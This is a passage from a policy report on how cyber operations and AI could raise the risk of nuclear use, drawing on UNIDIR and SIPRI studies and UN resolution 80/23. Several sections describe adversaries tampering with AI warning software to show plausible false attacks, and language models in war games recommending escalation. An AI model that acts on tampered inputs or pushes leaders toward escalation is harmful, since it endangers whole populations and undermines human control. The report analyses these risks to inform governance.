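Some of these texts have since changed. The United States issued a new Review in 2022, North Korea adopted a new nuclear law the same year, and Russia revised its principles in 2024.

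It is least clear when a cyberattack on infrastructure could lead to nuclear use, because terms like "vital interests" have no fixed meaning and each government decides which assets are critical. Pakistan's 2021 cybersecurity policy calls a cyberattack on critical infrastructure an act of aggression, and its nuclear policy covers all forms of aggression. Together, the two policies leave a nuclear response open, although the cybersecurity policy promises only "appropriate response measures". Wan and colleagues expect any decision about a nuclear response to depend on the harm to the population as well as on the target.

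Many command and warning systems serve conventional as well as nuclear forces, so an enemy might attack them only to help win a conventional war. If a state had threatened a nuclear response to such attacks and carried out the threat, it might start a nuclear war over an attack that had no nuclear purpose. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy outlet, concedes that the threat would make some sense if these systems had only nuclear functions, because an enemy would then have no reason to attack them except to prepare a nuclear strike.

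### Indirect effects

Cyber operations can also contribute to nuclear use without interfering with nuclear forces, for example by helping conventional attacks succeed. In 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a suspected nuclear reactor at Dair Alzour in Syria, allegedly after a cyber operation had kept Syrian air defences from detecting them. Syria had no nuclear weapons, but a nuclear-armed state in the same position would have to consider whether its missiles could be attacked the same way. Cyber support might also let conventional weapons carry out missions that once required nuclear weapons.

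Second, a cyber operation can affect communications. Wan and colleagues suggest that an operation that made NC3 unreliable could recreate the isolation of the Soviet submarine B-59, whose captain reportedly had no contact with Moscow in 1962. They class this as indirect, though they list interference with NC3 as an example of direct interaction. False information can also distort what governments tell each other, as in the exchange between Pakistan and Israel.

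The third effect is on decision-making. Leaders who discover a serious operation during a crisis may think they have little time and feel pressed to respond forcefully before they know who was responsible or why. In 2021, during a wave of ransomware attacks, in which attackers lock victims' data and demand payment, US officials said they were considering all options, including military ones.

An appendix covers three cases in which cyber operations apparently targeted suspected nuclear weapons programmes. The first is the Syrian raid. The second is Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and may have put a fifth of the plant's capacity out of action by late 2009. The third is an alleged US campaign against North Korean missile tests. The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that 88 per cent of North Korea's Musudan missile tests had failed, and linked some of the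 failures to sabotage. Of the three countries targeted, only North Korea already had nuclear weapons, and none of the operations led to nuclear use. According to the appendix, it is hard to draw conclusions about escalation from these cases.

These cases also show that responsibility can remain uncertain. Borrie's chapter attributes Stuxnet to Israeli intelligence, whereas the 2021 study says only that Iranian officials blamed the United States and Israel and that neither country has claimed responsibility. Some experts think such uncertainty makes escalation less likely, because a government will hesitate to retaliate if it might hit the wrong state. Wan and colleagues doubt that uncertainty would restrain a government whose most sensitive systems were under attack. Large operations leave more evidence than ordinary cybercrime, and in a crisis the government would already have a suspect.

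### An intrusion found during a crisis

Many analysts worry about a case that begins with ordinary spying. Suppose country A has entered a military network in country B to learn about B's forces. Months later, the two countries are close to war. B searches its networks more carefully and finds the intruder in a system that carries nuclear warnings and orders.

B knows that someone is there but not why. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) explains that most cyberattacks need preparation inside the target network, and that the operator often cannot distinguish this preparation from espionage. A's purpose may also have changed since it entered, because access gained for spying can help with a later attack.

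Suppose B's advisers think there is a 90 per cent chance that A is only spying. Ignoring the intrusion would probably be safe, but B would run a one in ten risk of being unable to retaliate when it needed to. A nuclear first strike would be far worse, since it would start a nuclear war even if A had only been spying. B is more likely to take a step in between, such as switching to backup communications, dispersing its mobile missiles, attacking A's networks or giving commanders more authority to launch.

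These steps could cause another misunderstanding. A may not know that B has found the intrusion, and so may see no obvious reason for B's missiles to leave their bases. It may conclude that B is preparing to strike, and raise the alert level of its own forces. B could then take A's alert as confirmation that the intrusion was part of an attack plan. Either government could still stop the escalation, for example by asking the other for an explanation. But A might be reluctant to admit spying, and B would have little reason to believe that A was only spying.

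Espionage that causes no alarm in peacetime may look like preparation for battle when tensions are high. Diplomats and experts made this point at an online workshop that UNIDIR held with two universities on 30 November and 1 December 2021. A report also titled *The Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* (Kawamoto, Krabill and Spencer, 2022) summarizes the discussion. Some participants thought states should accept a certain amount of spying as inevitable and agree on its limits. Such an agreement could help B if it specified which intrusions to treat as routine, but B would be least willing to tolerate intrusions into NC3.

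### Three groups of recommendations

Wan and colleagues first recommend stronger national cybersecurity. States would test their nuclear systems regularly, check suppliers, avoid dependence on a single system and train people to take over if automated functions fail. A government can do all this without an agreement with its rivals, though the tests may reveal serious weaknesses. The study cites a 2018 report in which the US Government Accountability Office said that Pentagon testers "routinely found mission-critical cyber vulnerabilities" in weapons under development, even with limited tests. Officials sometimes dismissed the results as unrealistic.

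Better security would make harmful intrusions rarer, but it would not help a state work out what an intruder wanted. The second group of measures is therefore meant to improve common understanding. Governments would discuss which operations they consider destabilizing, what their cyber forces are for and when they might consider nuclear use. The P5 is one proposed forum, and the wider discussion would include India, Israel and Pakistan.

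The workshop participants broadly supported more transparency but disagreed about how much was possible. Some doubted that governments would reveal weaknesses to a potential enemy, and at least one thought that worries about the survival of strategic systems would hinder transparency. Many expected binding rules on cyber operations to be hard to agree on. Some proposed an independent body to identify who was behind an attack, while others thought this possible only in the long term and preferred to begin with shared standards of evidence. The participants spoke on condition of anonymity, and Kawamoto and colleagues do not report how many held each view.

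The third group is about restraint. States could extend existing agreements on dangerous military incidents to cyber operations, notify each other of cyber exercises, use hotlines when something goes wrong, and promise not to interfere with certain systems.

### Would a pledge to leave NC3 alone work?

Before President Biden met President Putin in Geneva in June 2021, US officials reportedly sought an agreement to put nuclear command and control off limits to cyber operations in peacetime. At the meeting, Biden gave Putin a list of 16 infrastructure sectors that should be off limits.

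Even a pledge limited to peacetime would have helped in the example of countries A and B. A entered B's network before the crisis began, so if A had kept the pledge, B would have had nothing to find. But the pledge would have to cover espionage as well as sabotage, because the victim often cannot tell them apart. Governments would then have to give up intelligence about the weapons they fear most, and some of that intelligence may reassure them that no attack is coming.

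Entanglement makes the scope of a pledge hard to define. A pledge covering every satellite and network with a nuclear role would also protect much of an opponent's conventional war effort, while one covering only purely nuclear systems would leave out the shared ones that Acton worries about. The states could exchange lists of protected systems, but an enemy could use those lists to choose targets if the agreement failed. Carnegie researchers have considered general descriptions of the main components instead, which would reveal less but leave more room for dispute.

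Separating nuclear from conventional systems would make the boundary clearer, but Acton and colleagues think China may not want to, because keeping them mixed may help deter American attacks on its conventional forces. For Russia, the cost is a large obstacle.

Verification is harder still. Inspectors can count missile silos, but no state will open its command networks so that a rival can check them for intruders. A state that found a breach might keep quiet to protect its detection methods, or it might blame the wrong country. Cyber agreements can also lead to accusations of cheating, as when the United States accused China of breaking their 2015 agreement not to steal intellectual property through cyber operations.

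A pledge could still be useful without reliable verification. Wan and colleagues see a possible model in the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan on nuclear installations, which refers to "destruction or damage" and so could cover damage by cyber means. An NC3 pledge could also provide for consultation when a state found an intrusion, so that B could raise the matter before moving any missiles.

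Governments could also act alone by requiring the head of state to approve any cyber operation against NC3. Both the 2021 study and the workshop report include this idea. Outsiders could not confirm that a government followed the rule, but it would make an intelligence agency less likely to enter an NC3 network for routine reasons without any senior leader considering how the discovery would look in a crisis.

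## What do AI and autonomy change on each pathway?

Wan wrote little about artificial intelligence (AI) in the 2019 framework. On the accidental use pathway, Wan mentioned suggestions that machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data, could help operators search and analyse warning information. Wan's warning about hidden faults in new components also applied to this software. Some analysts wanted states to promise to keep people involved in decisions about early warning and NC3.

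John Borrie went further in UNIDIR's 2020 volume. Although it was still unclear how much nuclear forces used AI, Borrie expected states to use it to interpret warning data, support decisions and search for an adversary's mobile launchers. Uncrewed aircraft and submersibles might in time carry nuclear weapons. An AI system with no connection to a launcher could still affect nuclear use by advising leaders on whether to escalate.

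Borrie worried most about subversion. An adversary might tamper with an AI system or feed it false signals, and its users might not notice, because it is often hard to inspect how such a system reaches its results. If leaders discovered the tampering in a crisis, it could cause the same loss of trust that Borrie feared from cyber interference with NC3. Otherwise, they would base their decisions on distorted information.

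Borrie proposed three steps for new military technologies as a group. Governments would first try to understand how the technologies affect stability, through advisory boards, talks between armed forces and an international conference. Next, they would clarify or restrict behaviour, for example by declaring whether a hypersonic weapon is nuclear or conventional. Finally, they would restrict capabilities such as nuclear-armed cruise missiles. AI comes up mainly in the first step, where Borrie wanted rivals to understand its uses well enough to gain time in a crisis. None of the chapter's closing recommendations is specific to AI. One likely reason is that governments cannot check a rival's software as easily as they can count missiles or watch satellites.

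### AI risks sorted by pathway

Borrie organized the chapter by technology, with AI alongside missile defence, hypersonic weapons and cyber operations. The table below sorts the AI risks by Wan's pathways instead. This sorting is the present report's, not UNIDIR's, and some risks could appear in more than one row.

| Pathway | How AI could contribute | Does this require AI in NC3? |
|---|---|---|
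| Doctrinal | A state fears for its missiles and adopts launch on warning, or widens its conditions for nuclear use | No |
| Escalatory | AI-guided weapons or AI-aided intrusions damage nuclear forces during a conventional war | No |
| Escalatory | Software that advises leaders recommends escalation | Usually |
| Unauthorized | A chatbot helps a terrorist group design a weapon | No |
| Unauthorized | Automation removes officers who could refuse an illegal order | Yes |
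| Accidental | Warning software raises a false alarm and its operators believe it | Yes |

Several of these risks would remain even if every state kept AI out of NC3.

### One model reading two sensors

AI might make false alarms rarer. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation in India, lists this among the reasons states want the technology. A model trained on images of sunlit clouds might have recognized the reflections that set off the Soviet alarm in 1983. But AI could also weaken dual phenomenology, which relies on the two sensors failing independently.

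Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of two independent sensors raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 hours. The chance that both do so in the same hour is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 1,000,000. Now suppose that a single AI model reads both feeds and sometimes makes the same mistake about each, so that a tenth of the false alarms are common to both. These shared alarms occur in 1/1,000 × 1/10 of hours, or 1 in 10,000. The other false alarms still coincide by chance, but too rarely to change the total much. With the shared model, a false confirmation happens about every 14 months instead of about once in 114 years.

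Greater accuracy might not make up for the lost independence. If the model cut the false alarms on each feed to a tenth, and a tenth of the remainder were still shared, both feeds would be wrong together in about 1 of 100,000 periods, still ten times as often as with the original sensors. The model would have to cut false alarms to a hundredth to match the original sensors' rate of joint errors.

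The chip that failed in June 1980 was also between the sensors and the people who relied on them, but officers could check the sensors directly. A military that adopts AI could keep this check by giving officers direct access to the sensor data or by using a separate model for each feed.

Separate models would help less if they learned from the same data. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out that nuclear crises have been too rare to provide much training data. Two models trained on the same simulated attacks could share the simulation's errors. The report comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), where Wan now directs the programme on weapons of mass destruction. It groups the risks into AI in NC3, the nuclear balance, and non-nuclear weapons that use AI, rather than using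 Wan's four pathways.

Governments also fear that a warning system will miss a fast or stealthy attack. The SIPRI report warns that this fear could lead them to adopt AI faster and more widely. The fear could also lead to more false alarms, because a detector adjusted to miss fewer attacks will usually mistake more harmless events for attacks.

### Finding missiles and submarines

AI can help an enemy search for the submarines and mobile missiles a state would need to retaliate, by combining data from satellites, drones and underwater sensors. Su and colleagues cite researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who wrote in 2018 that China and Russia were increasingly worried about technology for tracking mobile launchers. A 2024 report from the US Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that AI and better sensors could expose missile submarines, and proposed mobile land-based missiles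 as a backup, although the Chinese researchers thought AI might expose that kind of weapon too.

Better tracking would not necessarily make a disarming strike possible. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state has 50 mobile launchers and its enemy has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. On average, five launchers would survive, which might be enough to destroy several cities. But the state cannot measure how well its enemy can track the launchers, and it may fear that missile defences would stop the few missiles it had left.

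A state could respond by building more weapons, hiding them better, or planning to launch on warning. Planning to launch on warning would be a change on the doctrinal pathway, but it would also make accidental use more likely, because leaders would have to act on a warning before any explosion had confirmed it. AI in the enemy's satellites could therefore make a false alarm more dangerous, even if the state's own warning system contained no AI.

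So far this is more a forecast than an observed effect. In 2020 a retired officer of China's rocket force said that China could retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons landed, and some analysts think India is developing a similar capability. According to the SIPRI report, nobody has yet directly linked AI to these efforts. Even without AI, missile defences and precise conventional weapons would give both countries reasons to want faster launches.

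### Faster wars and bad advice

During the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles with AI-based guidance and target recognition. One struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think having so little time gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use AI to respond faster. The lack of time resulted more from the missile's speed and the short distance than from its guidance software. But if Pakistan automated its assessment, an error could lead to escalation before anyone had time to correct it.

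Fabricated videos also spread during the conflict. They could influence nuclear decisions without interfering with any military system, much as a fake news story led Pakistan's defence minister to threaten Israel in 2016.

The war in Ukraine provides some evidence about the effects of attacks on nuclear-related forces. In 2024 and 2025, Ukrainian drones, some with AI guidance, damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers. In November 2024, Russia revised its doctrine to allow a nuclear response to aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear-armed backer. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, so such attacks do not automatically lead to nuclear use, even where a doctrine might permit it. However, Ukraine could not have followed the raids with a nuclear strike, and Russia might have interpreted the same damage very differently if the United States had caused it.

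AI could also make cyber operations against NC3 more effective, partly by finding software flaws much faster than people can. This would give intruders more ways in and make it more likely that a government discovers an intrusion during a crisis. Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws in their own systems, but engineers must test each repair before installing it in a warning system that has to run without interruption. This takes time, and an attacker needs only one flaw that they have not yet repaired.

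Software might also give leaders bad advice. Several studies and war games suggest that large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, could speed up decisions and contribute to escalation or nuclear use. A prominent 2024 paper by Rivera and colleagues on military and diplomatic decisions tested models that have since been replaced by much more capable ones, so its results are weak evidence about how current models would behave. The lack of real nuclear crises to test against is a more lasting problem, because a government could check a model's advice in thousands of simulations and still not know whether it would be good in a real crisis.

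### Unauthorized use

AI's effect on unauthorized use is harder to judge. A capable chatbot might explain weapon design to people who would otherwise need expert help, but technical advice would not remove a terrorist group's largest obstacle, obtaining the nuclear material. In October 2024 the White House called for tests of whether AI models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. The AI company Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on software that detects harmful nuclear-related conversations.

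If a government automated more of the steps between an order and a launch, fewer people would be in a position to refuse, as some Soviet officers did during the 1991 coup. Fewer insiders could also attempt an unauthorized launch, so the net effect on risk would depend on which jobs software replaced.

A machine that launched a weapon by itself would not fit this pathway well, because Wan's definition concerns people. A launch caused by a malfunction would be accidental use, and a launch by a system the government had authorized to retaliate could be doctrinal use.

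### General Assembly resolution 80/23

Most diplomacy on the subject has dealt with AI inside NC3. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the issue, resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution, which is not legally binding, demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over NC3 until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that confirm this and rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

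The preamble warns that AI could produce misleading outputs, leave less time for decisions and increase the risk of "accidental, unintended or unauthorized use". Accidental and unauthorized use are two of Wan's pathways, and "unintended" use could include some kinds of escalation. But the text does not cover the case of a state that changes its doctrine because AI threatens its missiles.

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

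*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) summarizes the reasons some of these governments gave. Russia thought the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the resolution left out AI's potential benefits for NC3, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan said the resolution overlooked risks outside NC3 and differences in how states manage their systems.

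The complaint about benefits is accurate, since the resolution mentions opportunities for AI only in disarmament and risk reduction. Pakistan's objection also has merit, because the resolution does not cover better tracking of missiles. Russia's argument would be more convincing if the talks it preferred were under way. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the major nuclear-armed states are not actively discussing how to put human control into practice.

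The Assembly also adopted a broader resolution on military AI, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. The United Nations lists Russia and the United States among the opponents, but not France or the United Kingdom, so the French and British objections were specific to the nuclear text. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States explained the change by saying it opposed "a global governance regime".

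### What human control secures

Several governments that did not support the resolution had already endorsed human control in some form. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". France, the United Kingdom and the United States had made a broader commitment in 2022, covering all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions. The resolution is broader than both because it covers NC3 systems as a whole.

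The difference would matter if a leader saw only what a machine had filtered. Suppose warning software scans thousands of signals, discards most of them as noise and displays twenty incoming missiles with a recommended response. The president has six minutes to decide and orders a launch. This satisfies the Biden–Xi formula because a human made the decision, but if a false alarm would produce the same display, the president would have given the same order even if there were no missiles.

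The 2022 commitment should cover this case, since filtering the warnings is critical to informing the decision. But Su and colleagues find that states have not fully explained which actions must remain under human control. It is unclear, for example, whether a person must examine the original sensor data or only supervise the software. Su and colleagues also warn of automation bias, in which people accept a machine's suggestions uncritically and mistake them for their own judgement.

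Human judgement can still catch a false alarm when the information comes from a machine. In 1983, Petrov doubted a warning of five missiles because he expected a real first strike to involve many more. This reasoning works only when the false warning is implausible. An adversary who tampered with the software could make it display a more believable attack, such as two hundred missiles, and Petrov's reasoning would not have helped.

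Effective control would therefore require officers to have an independent way to check the data, the authority to reject the software's conclusion, and enough time to do both. In the debate about conventional autonomous weapons, a 2024 report by the UN secretary-general similarly says operators need enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and the ability to interrupt or deactivate it. Time is the hardest requirement to meet in a nuclear crisis, especially for a state that plans to launch on warning.

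Even a narrow promise has some value, because it rules out a system that launches without any human decision. Russia has not formally made such a promise, but in December 2024 the commander of its Strategic Rocket Forces said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", wording that leaves room for a change of policy.

Some officials from non-nuclear states object to the principle for a different reason. They worry that insisting on human control could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Zimbabwe (2025) addressed this concern when explaining its vote for the draft resolution, saying its support was not a licence for any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons.

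### Proposals for the next steps

Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states identify the features of AI systems they find most destabilizing and consider how each could affect particular NC3 functions. This resembles Borrie's first step but is more specific. States would also set standards for testing AI, add hotlines for AI incidents, and agree on rules for dangerous encounters, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for ships and aircraft in 1972.

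Their most concrete proposal is an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They think no such system is in operation yet, although Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. A ban might be easier to agree on before states come to depend on these weapons. They add that the ban might have to cover all dual-capable vehicles, because a drone built for conventional weapons might also be able to carry a nuclear one. Armed forces would be much more reluctant to accept a ban that broad.

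Recent negotiations give limited grounds for optimism. At the NPT Review Conference in spring 2026, negotiators removed a reference to human control over nuclear weapons from the draft. In November 2026, separate UN talks on autonomous weapons ended with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, but Russian opposition weakened the agreement, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).
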